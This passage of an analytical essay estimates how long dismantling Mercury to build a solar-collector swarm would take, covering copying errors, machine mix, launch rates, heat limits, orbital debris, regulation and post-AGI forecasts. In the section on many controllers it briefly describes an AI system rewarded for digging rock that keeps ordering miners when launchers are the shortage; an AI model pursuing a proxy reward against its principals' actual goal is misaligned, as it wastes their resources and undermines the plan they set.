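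The difficulty is that making more copies per generation makes each generation longer. Freitas and Merkle point out that a machine working at a constant rate needs twice as long to make two copies as to make one. Ellery's 13 generations would then take as long as making 26 copies in sequence, which is slower than if each machine made one copy per generation. By Freitas and Merkle's formula, growth stays as fast as with one copy per generation only if making *D* copies takes log₂(*D* + 1) times as long as making one. For 1,000 copies that is about ten times as long, but a factory working at a constant rate would need 1,000 times as long. Six such generations would take 6,000 single-copy times instead of 55.

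The parts that matter most for accuracy could go through fewer copying steps than everything else. Suppose a set of master gauges weighs a thousandth as much as a factory. When an industry grows from 500 factories to 1,000, it needs 500 new sets, which together weigh half as much as a factory. If gauges took no longer to make per kilogram than other equipment, one workshop the size of a factory could make them all in half a doubling time. Repeating this every ten doublings would keep every gauge within six copying steps of the original, while the factories multiplied at their normal pace. Even if gauges took ten times as long to make, the work would occupy only about five of the 1,000 factories.

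Building every machine in a central plant would go further. Ellery and Eiben consider this in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* as a way to keep replicators under control, but they recognise that growth would no longer be exponential, because the machines the plant made could not add to its capacity.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Accurate copying does not protect against a mistake in the design. A flawed part passes inspection because it matches the drawing, and the master files preserve the flaw. Voting between machines doesn't help either if they all share the mistake. The Space Shuttle had four computers that ran in step and outvoted any one that failed, but an error in their shared software could have made all four fail together. NASA therefore gave a fifth computer independently written software.

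Rapid growth can make a copied flaw look harmless. Suppose the flaw makes every factory break down permanently after five doubling times. While the industry is growing, nearly all of its factories are younger than that. Only about 3 per cent reach that age in each doubling time, so the project takes about 57 doubling times instead of 55. When building stops, no new factories replace the old ones, and all of them fail within five doubling times.

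Anyone watching the oldest machines would have plenty of warning of this flaw, because the seed would break down when the industry had only about 30 factories. A flaw that depends on scale is harder to find early, because it might appear only when machines face overheated ground, crowded orbits or metal-rich rock from near the core.

A safety device meant to prevent runaway copying could also stop the work too early. Ellery proposes a counter made of blank memory cells. Each factory removes one cell before it copies itself, and the copy inherits the shortened counter, so the whole population counts down together. If the designers allowed 50 rounds for a project that needed 55, every factory would stop copying at the same time, with about 3 per cent of the planned industry built.

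The delay from a halt depends on what still works. Engineers could correct a software fault by radio, perhaps within hours of understanding it. If the flaw destroyed the machines, growth would have to restart from whatever survived. Keeping a thousandth of the industry on an independent design would limit the loss to ten doublings, or 15 years at 18 months each. With a reserve of one factory in a million, recovery would take 20 doublings, or 30 years.

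## Logistics and coordination at planetary scale

Even if every machine can copy itself perfectly, someone has to decide which machines to build. Sandberg has said he worries less about heat than about working out how many of each kind to build at each moment. Some coordination problems lengthen every doubling, so a project with 55 doublings is delayed 55 times. Others appear only near the end, when launch sites and orbits fill up, and limit how fast the last of the work can be done.

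### Building the right mix of machines

Suppose that each day a miner digs 10 tonnes of rock, a launcher throws 50 tonnes into space, and an orbiting factory turns 5 tonnes into collectors. An industry with 16 of each handles only 80 tonnes a day, because its factories can't process more. Half of its mining capacity and nine-tenths of its launch capacity stand idle. If the 48 machines were instead 15 miners, 3 launchers and 30 factories, they would handle 150 tonnes a day.

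Planners could fix part of this quickly, since adding 16 factories would double output. Further growth would require more miners as well as more factories, and another launcher wouldn't help until there were 80 miners and 160 factories.

On Mercury, planners would have to balance hundreds of kinds of machine and order them well ahead of demand. If a launcher takes a year to build and the industry doubles every 18 months, launchers ordered to match today's output of rock will be able to carry only 63 per cent of the rock being produced by the time they are ready. Ordering for the expected output avoids this, but leaves launchers idle if growth is slower than expected. A persistent mismatch slows every doubling. If a tenth of the industry's capacity always stood idle, 55 doublings that would otherwise take 82 years would take 92.

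Planners also must choose when to switch from building machines to building collectors. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, from Binder's series, relies on the turnpike theorem from economics. Whatever the final product is, the fastest long-term plan is to expand the industries that help the whole economy grow, and to switch to the final product only near the end.

In the simplest case, a machine can make either copies of itself or collectors. The best time to switch from copies to collectors is 1/λ before the deadline, where λ is the growth rate. An industry that doubles every 18 months would therefore switch 26 months before the deadline, and until then would make no collectors beyond those it needs for its own power. If it put half its capacity into collectors from the start, each doubling would take three years.

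### Rebalancing an existing economy

Binder's model shows how long a bad starting mix of industries can delay growth. The US economy produces too many consumer goods, and too little metal and machinery, to grow at its maximum rate. The model divides it into 71 industries, assumes full automation and keeps consumption at today's level. A planner then chooses which plants to run, expand or leave idle. Binder measures the economy's size by its energy output, because producing anything takes energy. Energy is also the slowest to grow of the most important industries.

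| How plants operate | Energy output doubles | Quadruples | Grows eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The table leaves out construction delays. Plausible delays would raise the round-the-clock figure for the first doubling from 2.4 to about 4 years. The second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, because by then the economy has most of the machinery it was short of.

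With today's operating hours, three doublings would take 3.9 years at the maximum growth rate instead of 7.7. Rebalancing therefore adds nearly four years, or about two if plants run round the clock, and delays later doublings very little.

There are few shortcuts. Demolishing existing buildings and reusing their parts saves a few months at most. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't help either, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

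A seed factory for Mercury could arrive with the right mix of machines, but the best mix would change when power started coming from space, when miners reached the metal core, and when factories switched from making machines to making collectors. If each change caused as much delay as rebalancing the US economy, the three would add 6 to 12 years. Planners who anticipated the changes could prepare and lose less time.

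Binder used 71 industries because finding the best path for all 398 in the detailed data was impractically slow. An industry on Mercury would have far more than 398 kinds of parts, so its planners would probably have to set broad targets and leave the details to local managers or prices.

### Trillions of loads a second

Removing most of Mercury in four years means launching about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ kilograms a second, or 2.6 trillion one-tonne loads. A load would have to leave every 29 square metres of ground each second. A launcher that accelerates its cargo at 1,000 times the Earth's gravity needs a track about 900 metres long to reach Mercury's escape speed. If each launcher fired one tonne a second and lay flat on its own patch of ground, it could be no more than 3 centimetres wide.

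Launchers would therefore have to handle far more than a tonne a second. The table compares the 31-year schedule with the fastest rate that heat would allow if the surface were at 1,000 K and the launchers wasted as much energy as they put into lifting.

| Distance between launchers | Number of launchers | Each launches, on the 31-year schedule | Each launches, at the heat-limited rate |
|---|---|---|---|
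| 1 km | 75 million | 35,000 tonnes a second | 6 tonnes a second |
| 10 km | 750,000 | 3.5 million tonnes a second | 630 tonnes a second |
| 100 km | 7,500 | 350 million tonnes a second | 63,000 tonnes a second |

On the 31-year schedule, launchers spaced a kilometre apart would each fire the equivalent of an unbroken column of rock nearly two metres thick, moving at more than 4 kilometres a second. Just lifting that rock would take each launcher about 17 times as much power as the whole world used in 2019. A launcher firing six tonnes a second would still be ambitious, but much closer to something engineers might build.

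The cargo would also block incoming power beams and outgoing heat. If one-tonne loads left at random from all over the planet on the 31-year schedule, they would be about 50 metres apart just above the ground and would stop almost all light. Each load would have to weigh about 12,000 tonnes for even a third of the light to get through. Launching along fixed lanes would clear much of the sky, especially if the lanes were few and thick. At the heat-limited rate, one-tonne loads would block less than 1 per cent of the light.

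None of this would slow the early doublings. Halfway through the 48 doublings of launch capacity in the 31-year plan, Mercury would be losing about 570,000 tonnes a second. Launchers that each handled one tonne a second could then be 11 kilometres apart.

### Launching from ground that is disappearing

Miners working at the speed of the 31-year schedule would lower the surface by roughly a kilometre a day at first, about the length of a launcher. They could leave each launcher standing on a pillar of rock and dig around it. But even strong rock would crush under its own weight in a pillar about 18 kilometres high, so they would have to move the launcher in less than three weeks. At the heat-limited rate, the surface would drop 10 to 20 centimetres a day, and the same pillar could last for centuries.

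Moving launchers in rotation would keep the work going but would require spares. If each one spent a fifth of its time moving, the project would need a quarter more launchers.

Mercury would have less room for launch sites as it shrank. Once seven-eighths of its mass was gone, only a quarter of its original surface area would remain, so each remaining site would have to launch four times as much mass to keep the total rate constant. Each site would need no more power, though, because lifting a kilogram off the planet would take only a quarter as much energy.

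### When launchers don't multiply

If launch capacity doesn't keep doubling, even a much smaller project could take centuries. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (Smith, 2021) models a swarm of 5.5 billion satellites around Mars, enough to match the world's 2019 energy use. With a single electromagnetic launcher sending up one satellite every five seconds, the swarm is nowhere near complete after 125 years. Launching all the satellites would take about 870 years, however much power was available.

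Smith then adds one launcher a year. The swarm reaches its target in 47 years if 90 per cent of its power goes back into construction, 60 years at 70 per cent and 83 years at 50 per cent. Doubling the time to build a satellite from four weeks to eight makes almost no difference.

Smith calls the growth in launch capacity exponential, but adding one launcher a year makes the maximum launch rate grow linearly. At that pace, the project would take about 42 years even with unlimited power. If the number of launchers doubled every two years instead, it could take less than 17. Removing all of Mercury by adding one of Smith's launchers a year would take about 19 million years.

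Smith prefers Mars partly because Mercury is hard to reach. Entering orbit around Mercury requires a change in speed of 12.6 kilometres a second, compared with 2.8 for Mars. The BepiColombo mission's planned route to Mercury took seven years and nine planetary flybys. A seed factory waiting for a replacement part from Earth could therefore lose years, but the delay would matter much less once the industry made its own parts.

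### Putting the collectors in place

Collectors that stay near Mercury's orbital plane are fairly easy to place. Tilting an orbit by five degrees takes a change in velocity of about 4 kilometres a second, roughly what it takes to escape from Mercury. A band extending five degrees either side of the plane covers nearly 9 per cent of the sphere around the Sun, so the swarm could fit within it until the last three or four doublings.

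A complete swarm also needs collectors that pass over the Sun's poles. Tilting an orbit that far requires a velocity change of about 68 kilometres a second and at least 250 times as much energy per kilogram as lifting the material off Mercury. Collectors could use the pressure of sunlight instead of fuel to tilt their orbits, but heavy ones would do so very slowly.

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) gives a formula for the shortest time in which sunlight can substantially change an orbit. At Mercury's distance, that time is about six months for a collector weighing ten grams per square metre, but nearly 200 years for the 3.92 kilograms per square metre in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Without powerful engines, the five years they allow for processing and placement would not be enough. Slow placement would delay the complete swarm but not the dismantling, which needs only a quarter of 1 per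 cent of the Sun's output.

Collectors also shade one another. If they were scattered at random and their total area equalled that of the sphere, they would catch only 63 per cent of the light. Catching 95 per cent would take three times that area.

The swarm would shade the Earth much earlier. Collectors with an area equal to 1 per cent of the sphere, spread evenly through the ten-degree band, would cover more than a tenth of the band. The Earth lies in line with it for about half of each year and would lose more than a tenth of its sunlight during that time. Turning each collector edge-on as it passed between the Earth and the Sun would prevent this, but every owner would have to do it reliably. A collector near Mercury's distance would be edge-on for less than seven hours in every 116 days, so it would lose very little power.

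### Collisions and debris

If collectors stopped steering and their orbits began to cross, they would grind one another to dust. Lacki's simulations show that this would happen quickly because, at collision speeds, even small fragments gouge large craters and throw out pieces big enough to shatter other collectors.

Lacki finds that in a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with fully random orbits, the average collector would collide with another within about two months. Debris would destroy the swarm in a little over two days. Lacki's formulas give shorter times at Mercury's distance, where orbits are faster.

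| Share of the sphere covered | Average time before a collector collides | Time for debris to destroy the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 38,000 years | 700 years |
| 0.25 per cent | 15 years | 100 days |
| 1 per cent | 4 years | 26 days |
| 100 per cent | 2 weeks | 6 hours |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. In Lacki's model, every object has the same resistance to impact. Thin film might behave differently, because a small fragment could punch a hole in it without shattering the rest.

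Orderly orbits prevent collisions. Lacki suggests circular belts at slightly different distances from the Sun, each tilted a little more than the last, so that neighbours move in almost the same direction. Circular orbits at the same distance always cross, so each belt needs its own space. If that space has to be as deep as the collectors are wide, a swarm covering 1 per cent of the sphere needs a shell only about 1.2 million kilometres thick. A complete swarm would have to extend from Mercury's orbit to nearly three times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

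Flat sheets that always faced the Sun could pack more closely, but a complete swarm near Mercury would probably still need crossing orbits, with collectors timed to pass through gaps in one another's belts. Every collector would then need working navigation and propulsion. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) describes a proposal by McInnes to avoid some of the crossings by using the pressure of sunlight to hold very light collectors at high latitudes.

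Builders would have plenty of time to react to natural disturbances. Lacki estimates that Jupiter's gravity would wreck an unattended swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun in a few hundred thousand years. Pressure from sunlight could change the speed of even a 3.92-kilogram collector by about 240 metres a second each year, which is ample for orbital corrections.

Stray cargo is a more immediate danger. If builders removed the whole planet in one-tonne loads and lost one load in a million, more than 300 trillion tonnes of rock would be drifting around the Sun. If that rock spread through the ten-degree band to a depth of 6 million kilometres, each square kilometre of collector would be hit about twice a year. Lifting only enough material for a complete swarm of ten-gram collectors would cut that to about one hit every 400 years.

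### Many controllers and rival owners

No single controller could steer the whole swarm. A signal would take more than six minutes to cross a swarm orbiting at Mercury's distance from the Sun, and a collector would travel about 18,000 kilometres in that time. Many AI systems would have to make the urgent decisions, even if they all followed a common plan. They could also accidentally work against one another. For example, a system rewarded for digging as much rock as possible might keep ordering miners when the industry was short of launchers.

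Rival owners would not necessarily slow the work. Ten owners who started with equal seeds would together have ten times as much machinery as one, which saves about three doublings. They would come into conflict when they needed the same launch lanes or orbits. An owner who spent less on tracking would keep all the savings, but the resulting debris would threaten everyone. Incompatible parts or sabotage could lengthen every doubling, while disputes over orbits would mostly affect the last few doublings.

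The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming Mercury as their territory. It has no rule on who may own material mined there, and no specific rule on using up a planet.

### Delay by law or agreement

Governments might slow or postpone the project, and the delay would depend on what they restricted. A ten-year ban would add ten years. A cap on the growth rate would lengthen every doubling, so if the industry could double only once every five years, 55 doublings would take 275 years. A cap on launches would have no effect until the industry reached it, and would then limit the rate of dismantling, as heat does.

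Agreements like these might not last. In Moorhouse's interview, Binder discusses why competition makes restraint on growth unstable. Binder also expects a geopolitical race to push countries to reinvest much more of their output, because one country could overtake another within a few years. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

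The incentive to cheat would be strongest early. An owner who secretly started ten years before everyone else, and whose machinery doubled every 18 months, would have about 100 times as much of it as any rival starting with a seed factory of the same size. Inspectors would therefore need to find seed factories while they were still small. A growth cap would be harder to enforce than a ban, since inspectors would have to measure how fast each permitted industry was expanding.

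A limit on the total mass removed would be easier to check and might hardly hinder the builders. If a treaty protected 99 per cent of Mercury, the remaining 1 per cent would hold nearly eight times as much material as a complete swarm of ten-gram collectors needs.

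## Combining the limits to find which one sets the completion time

The limits on dismantling Mercury act at different stages of the work. Missing parts and slow copying hold back the early growth, and waste heat takes over later, so the completion time is roughly a sum:

total time = time to a first working replicator + (number of doublings × doubling time) + heat-limited phase.

If the industry doubles every year, lifting the material for a swarm of ten-gram collectors takes about 75 years, while removing the whole planet under the same conditions takes about 22,000 years. The doubling time accounts for much of the 75 years but almost none of the 22,000.

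### The time before doubling starts

Most published estimates measure the time from when a working seed is in place. Armstrong and Sandberg, for example, begin with a square kilometre of solar panels already on Mercury. Reaching that point could take decades. Metzger and colleagues allow about 20 years for industry on the Moon to become self-sufficient, and people on Earth would operate the first machines there by remote control. A radio signal travels to the Moon and back in under three seconds, but a round trip to Mercury takes 9 to 25 minutes, so machines on Mercury would have to work without a human operator from the start.

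Smith allows only four years to set up the first infrastructure on Mars. The same schedule depended on a large spacecraft landing there in 2024, which did not happen.

The totals below that include this stage allow 15 years for it. That is a guess, and it assumes that engineers on Earth solve most of the problems with furnace linings and chips before launch.

### The switch point

A surface at 1,000 K radiates 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts. If machines release one joule of heat for every joule they put into lifting (*w* = 1), they can use twice that much power, or a little under 10¹⁹ watts. For other waste ratios,

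usable power = heat radiated × (1 + 1/*w*).

The first square kilometre of collectors delivers 3 billion watts. Reaching the switch point at 10¹⁹ watts means multiplying that power by about 3 billion, which takes roughly 32 doublings. Beyond that point, a new launcher can run only if another one stops. Covering a whole sphere around the Sun takes 55 doublings of collector area, but those after the 32nd would not make material leave Mercury any faster.

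The number of doublings changes little with the conditions on the planet. Letting the surface reach 2,000 K adds four, and cutting *w* from 1 to 0.1 adds two or three. The size of the seed matters more. One of NASA's 100-tonne lunar factories would use 1.7 megawatts, so an industry that started with just one would need about 43 doublings.

After the switch point, mass leaves at a constant rate, and the heat-limited phase lasts

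22,000 years × (share of Mercury lifted) × *w* × (1,000 K / *T*)⁴.

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* provides a check on the formula by showing that removing a small fraction α of the planet takes about (5/3)α of its binding energy. A complete swarm of ten-gram collectors needs 0.13 per cent of Mercury, and lifting that much material takes 3.8 × 10²⁷ joules. At *w* = 1, a surface at 1,000 K would allow this in about 28 years, and the formula gives the same answer.

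### Four cases at three growth rates

The table uses doubling times of one month, one year and five years. One year is Binder's rough figure for a fully automated economy using present-day methods.

The evidence for a one-month doubling time is much weaker. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a minimal solar power system would still double in ten days to a month if every step in the supply chain added twelve days of delay. Energy would therefore allow monthly doubling on Earth, but nobody has shown that robots and chip factories could double that fast.

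A copying time of five years comes close to fitting a trend that Sandberg describes in *What kinds of grand futures are there?*. Across living things and machines, copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of mass. It is about 10⁷ seconds times *M*^(1/4), with *M* in kilograms. On that trend, a replicator that copies itself in a month weighs 5 grams, one that takes a year weighs 100 kilograms, and one that takes five years weighs about 60 tonnes. Sandberg notes that some technological systems are much faster than this, so the trend doesn't rule out a heavy factory that copies itself every year.

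In each cell, the first number is the years spent doubling and the second is the length of the heat-limited phase. Neither includes the time needed to produce a first replicator.

| Finishing line and conditions | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole planet, 1,000 K, *w* = 1 | 3 + 22,000 ≈ 22,000 | 32 + 22,000 ≈ 22,000 | 160 + 22,000 ≈ 22,000 |
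| Whole planet, 2,000 K, *w* = 0.1 | 3 + 140 = 143 | 38 + 140 = 178 | 190 + 140 = 330 |
| Ten-gram swarm, 1,000 K, *w* = 1 | 3 + 28 = 31 | 32 + 28 = 60 | 160 + 28 = 188 |
| Ten-gram swarm, 1,000 K, *w* = 0.1 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 34 + 3 = 37 | 170 + 3 = 173 |

If the industry doubles every five years instead of every month, removing all of Mercury with its surface at 1,000 K takes less than 1 per cent longer. Sandberg remarks that to get a construction time of millennia, "you need to assume replicators that are very large and heavy". That holds for a thin swarm, but even gram-sized replicators would take 22,000 years to remove the whole planet at that surface temperature.

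Such a long project would also have to maintain its first collectors for most of its duration. According to Lacki, a swarm as heavy as a rocky planet would start to disturb its own orbits after about a thousand revolutions, or roughly 240 years at Mercury's distance from the Sun.

The hotter, more efficient version cuts the time to dismantle the whole planet to centuries, but its machines must be nearly lossless and work on molten ground. The 31-year figure for a ten-gram swarm with monthly doublings matches Armstrong and Sandberg's total only by coincidence, since their plan removes nearly 800 times as much mass.

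The summed times are slightly too long, because the launchers also lift material during the doublings. By the switch point, they have lifted as much as they would in 1.4 doubling times at the full rate. With five-year doublings and *w* = 0.1, that is more than the ten-gram swarm needs, so the builders would finish after about 162 years instead of 173, before reaching the heat limit.

These totals only cover the time until the last material leaves the planet. Making that material into collectors and moving them into place adds one more processing delay. A five-year delay would hardly affect the 188-year total, but it would nearly double the six-year total.

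If the doubling time is one to two years, the most likely range, and the first replicator takes 15 years, the ten-gram swarm takes about 50 to 110 years, depending on *w*. If half of the lifted rock were useless, the upper figure would be closer to 140 years.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time from a baseline. The baseline assumes 15 years to a first replicator, a collector area that starts at one square kilometre and doubles every year, a surface at 1,000 K and *w* = 1.

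| Input changed | Ten-gram swarm | Whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 years | 22,000 years |
| Collectors weigh 100 g per m² | 330 years | No change |
| *w* = 9 | 300 years | 200,000 years |
| Doubling time of five years | 200 years | 22,000 years |
| Half of the lifted rock is useless | 104 years | No change |
| First replicator takes 30 years | 90 years | 22,000 years |
| Growth starts from one 100-tonne factory | 86 years | 22,000 years |
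| Surface at 2,000 K | 53 years | 1,400 years |
| *w* = 0.1 | 52 years | 2,300 years |
| Doubling time of one month | 46 years | 22,000 years |

Before the switch point, time is proportional to the doubling time. After it, time is proportional to the mass lifted and to *w*, and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the temperature. For the swarm, underestimating the weight of a collector or the heat from refining therefore causes the largest errors, followed by underestimating the doubling time. For the whole planet, only *w* and the temperature matter.

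Bradbury reached a similar ranking in 1999 without a heat limit. In his simulations, the collectors' mass per square metre and the time needed to move them into place had the greatest effect. Leitl replied that these were not the relevant questions and that the bottleneck was obviously elsewhere, then pressed the point about heat. The two positions are more compatible than either of them seems to have noticed, because if heat limits how fast mass can leave, every extra gram of collector adds to the wait.

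Speeding up one phase shortens the total less than a setback lengthens it, because the other phases still take as long as before. Combining monthly doublings with *w* = 0.1 cuts the swarm's total to about 21 years, 15 of which are spent developing the first replicator on Earth. Most estimates leave out this development work, but here it adds more time than any phase on Mercury.

The break-even doubling time makes the comparison simple. It is the doubling time at which the two later phases last equally long:

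| Finishing line and conditions | Break-even doubling time |
|---|---|
| Whole planet, 1,000 K, *w* = 1 | 700 years |
| Whole planet, 2,000 K, *w* = 0.1 | 3.7 years |
| Ten-gram swarm, 1,000 K, *w* = 1 | 11 months |
| Ten-gram swarm, 1,000 K, *w* = 0.1 | 1 month |

The growth phase takes longer than the heat-limited phase if industry doubles more slowly than this, and less time if it doubles faster. Which assumption matters most therefore depends on how much mass the project needs to lift. With yearly doublings, a surface at 1,000 K and *w* = 1, the two phases take equally long when that mass is about 4.7 × 10²⁰ kilograms, which is the mass of a complete swarm at 11 grams per square metre.

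Some definitions of completion require so little material that heat never matters. *Which occurs first*, a post about a bet, defines a Dyson sphere as human power consumption above 17 exawatts (1.7 × 10¹⁹ watts), about a million times today's. Reaching that level from one square kilometre takes between 32 and 33 doublings, which is almost exactly at the switch point. Even at Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, launchers working at the heat-limited rate could lift the material for all the collectors in about a day.

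The bet is on whether this happens before the world economy grows fivefold, which would take about 51 years at historical growth rates, according to the post. If the first replicator took 15 years, the industry would have to double at least every 13 months for this to happen first. The same machines would presumably speed up economic growth too, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Builders could also avoid the heat-limited phase by mining Mercury until it gets too hot and then using the accumulated power and machinery on the asteroids, as both Bradbury and *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggest. With yearly doublings and *w* = 1, the launchers would have lifted about 5 per cent of the material for a ten-gram swarm by the switch point. If the industry could keep doubling among the asteroids, it would supply the rest in four or five more years, plus travel time, instead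 of nearly three decades.

### When missing parts or slower copies take over

The ranking assumes that the industry can make all its own parts. If it instead imports a gram of chips per tonne of machinery, as in the earlier example, exponential growth ends after about 34 yearly doublings, nine short of the switch point. After that, the industry adds a fixed 10¹⁵ kilograms of machinery a year.

NASA's factory would use about 17 watts per kilogram. If the whole industry used power at that rate and put half of it into lifting, each kilogram of machinery could lift about 30 kilograms of rock a year. Lifting the material for a ten-gram swarm would then take about another 165 years. The total, not counting the first replicator, would be about 200 years instead of 71.

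If the industry had to import 4 per cent of its mass, the swarm would take more than 30,000 years. No change in the previous section's table delays the swarm nearly as much, so an estimate that leaves out closure is unreliable even if its figures for heat and doubling time are good. Importing a gram per tonne would add only a few hundred years to the 22,000 needed to dismantle the whole planet, but importing 4 per cent would stretch the work to nearly a million years.

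A slowdown that compounds from one generation to the next can also change which phase takes longer. If each generation takes 5 per cent longer than the last, 32 doublings take 75 times as long as the first. With a first doubling of one year, the growth phase for the ten-gram swarm lasts 75 years, which is well over twice as long as the heat-limited phase instead of about the same length. At 10 per cent, growth takes 200 years. For the slowdown to matter as much when removing the whole planet at 1,000 K, each generation would have to be about a third slower than the one before.

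Technical progress, by contrast, shortens the doubling time. If it starts at one year and falls to six months after three doublings, the 32 doublings take less than 18 years, and the heat-limited phase becomes the longer one even for the thin swarm.

### A checklist for published estimates

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who forecast the effects of advanced AI rarely work out how hard particular projects such as Dyson swarms would be. It recommends defining the technology concretely, stating what the AI can do, estimating the time or resources needed, and then varying the assumptions. It could name only one public example of this kind of work, Binder's study of energy production.

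Better AI could shorten the first two terms of the sum by speeding up design and improving the machines. It cannot change how much heat a surface radiates at a given temperature, so it could shorten the third term only by finding lighter collectors, less wasteful machinery or another source of material.

The checklist applies the same approach to estimates that somebody else has already made.

| Question | Sign that the estimate leaves it out | Example |
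|---|---|---|
| Is it a construction time at all? | It divides an amount of energy by a power | The 174 years repeated by Boyle |
| What counts as finished? | It says "Dyson swarm" but gives no mass or share of sunlight | Headlines about Smith's Mars swarm, which would only match the Earth's consumption |
| When does the clock start? | The first factory or array already works | Armstrong and Sandberg |
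| What doubles? | It gives the time to make a collector, but not the time to make another factory | Kurzgesagt |
| Where does every part come from? | It gives the mass of a seed but no list of imports | Kokotajlo's colony |
| Where does the heat go? | Power on the planet keeps rising, with no surface temperature | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Do copies stay as good as the original? | Every doubling takes the same time, with no failures | Kurzgesagt |
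| Who keeps the orbits clear? | The work ends at launch | Kokotajlo |

A very short total often suggests that the estimate treats energy as the only limit. Bradbury estimated 11 days for Mercury and added that the Sun's full output could then take apart everything else except Jupiter and Saturn in about 12 years. Neither figure accounts for surface temperature.

Harry's claim that a swarm could be built within decades is a useful test because it is detailed enough to check. The swarm would be finished when it could catch 1 per cent of the Sun's light and focus it on the Sun's surface to drive off gas, which would slow the Sun's brightening. Harry puts the collectors at ten solar radii from the Sun's centre and says that making them from foil half a millimetre thick would take 0.7 per cent of Mercury's mass.

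Foil covering 1 per cent of the sphere at ten solar radii would weigh only 0.007 per cent of Mercury, because the area is much smaller than it would be at Mercury's distance. The figure of 0.7 per cent probably comes from Harry writing a percentage as if it were a fraction. At 1,000 K and *w* = 1, lifting 0.7 per cent of the planet would take about 150 years, which is too long for the claim. With the smaller mass, the heat-limited phase lasts less than two years, so the heat limit does not rule out the claim.

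That leaves the doubling time, which Harry gives for the machines on Ceres but not for those on Mercury. At one year per doubling, the swarm would take a little over 30 years after the first replicator, so "decades" is reasonable if the machines can make all their own parts, which Harry does not list. The location is also a problem, because a dark sheet at ten solar radii would settle at around 1,500 K, hot enough to melt aluminium. Mirrors absorb less light, but bare metal radiates heat poorly, so the foil would need a coating that stays reflective at high temperatures.

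## What a slower disassembly changes in forecasts of expansion after AGI

Some forecasts predict that machines or people will spread beyond the solar system soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work people do. Several assume that a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun will supply the power. If the swarm takes a century to build instead of a few years, expansion may start somewhat later, and the competition to lead it could turn out quite differently. The delay would hardly change the share of the universe that expansion eventually reaches.

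### Who relies on fast construction

Kokotajlo's four-year estimate comes from an exchange about the same Effective Altruism Forum post on space governance that estimates 20 to 60 years for a full swarm. The post, by a user named JordanStone, describes three stages of competition, for control of the Earth, then of the Sun's energy, then of the galaxy. JordanStone thinks that if nobody has won on Earth soon after superintelligent AI arrives, somebody will probably win by building large infrastructure in space.

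Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, asked why construction should definitely take more than 20 years. In the exchange that followed, JordanStone suggested that factories might turn asteroid rock into collectors within days or weeks, but made a common mistake by treating Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year processing delay as a doubling time.

Kokotajlo's case for very fast copying depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. In another discussion, he guessed that a million superintelligent AIs, with a nation of people to carry out their instructions, would have about a 50 per cent chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory within a few years. Taken at face value, that guess calls for two separate forecasts rather than an average. If a nanofactory allowed monthly doubling and wasted little heat, a swarm of ten-gram collectors might take about 20 years, including the work on a first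 replicator. Without a nanofactory, the swarm would take 50 to 110 years.

Other forecasts take the time that progress would normally need and divide it by a speed-up. *The future will be weirder than that* reasons that superhuman AI working 100 times as fast could make 500 years of advances in about five, including self-replicating probes. *The most important thing we'll ever do* suggests that people could develop space within two decades, because a century of growth might take only ten years. This method makes sense for research, but much less for construction. In the baseline case, the ten-gram swarm takes 75 years: 15 for the first replicator, 32 for doubling and 28 for waiting for Mercury to cool. Speeding up only the work on the first replicator 100-fold would leave about 60 years, while dividing the whole total by 100 would give nine months.

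The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI, expects superhuman AI agents to develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Her forecast is about invention, so it could be right even if Mercury took millennia to dismantle. Accelerating a one-kilogram craft to 99 per cent of the speed of light would take as much energy as the world used in 17 hours in 2019, assuming the launcher wasted half the energy.

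### When the AI might be ready

Forecasters now expect the AI itself much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, responds to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent.

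All of them now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, they treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

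If such AI began designing a replicator in 2028 and needed the 15 years assumed earlier, the first one would work in about 2043. With a doubling time of one to two years, the ten-gram swarm would be complete between about 2078 and 2138. A five-year error in the AI forecast would move those dates by five years, while a one-year error in the doubling time would move them by 32 years.

*The Industrial Explosion* also forecasts that physical growth will start after the rapid improvement of AI and proceed more slowly. In the first stage, AI directs human labour. This could start immediately on Earth because the workers and factories already exist. Mercury has neither, so a project there would have to begin at the second stage, with fully autonomous factories.

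### How capable, and how hard

Epoch AI's July 2026 essay on AI futurism splits the usual argument for rapid technological change into two claims. The first is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. Epoch AI has studied the evidence for this and considers it quite plausible. The second, which forecasters have hardly examined, is that enough capable AIs could then build almost anything within a few years.

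In the essay, which gives their own views, JS Denain and Anson Ho consider two common ways of supporting the second claim inadequate. Economic growth forecasts don't show when a specific technology will arrive, and animal breeding rates are weak evidence about machines.

In response to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, Denain and Ho suggest considering the simpler case of a billion AIs as good as top human experts. If those AIs could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Applied to Mercury, this method gives the longest plausible time for disassembly, while the heat limit gives the shortest time possible for any AI using the same machinery and surface temperature.

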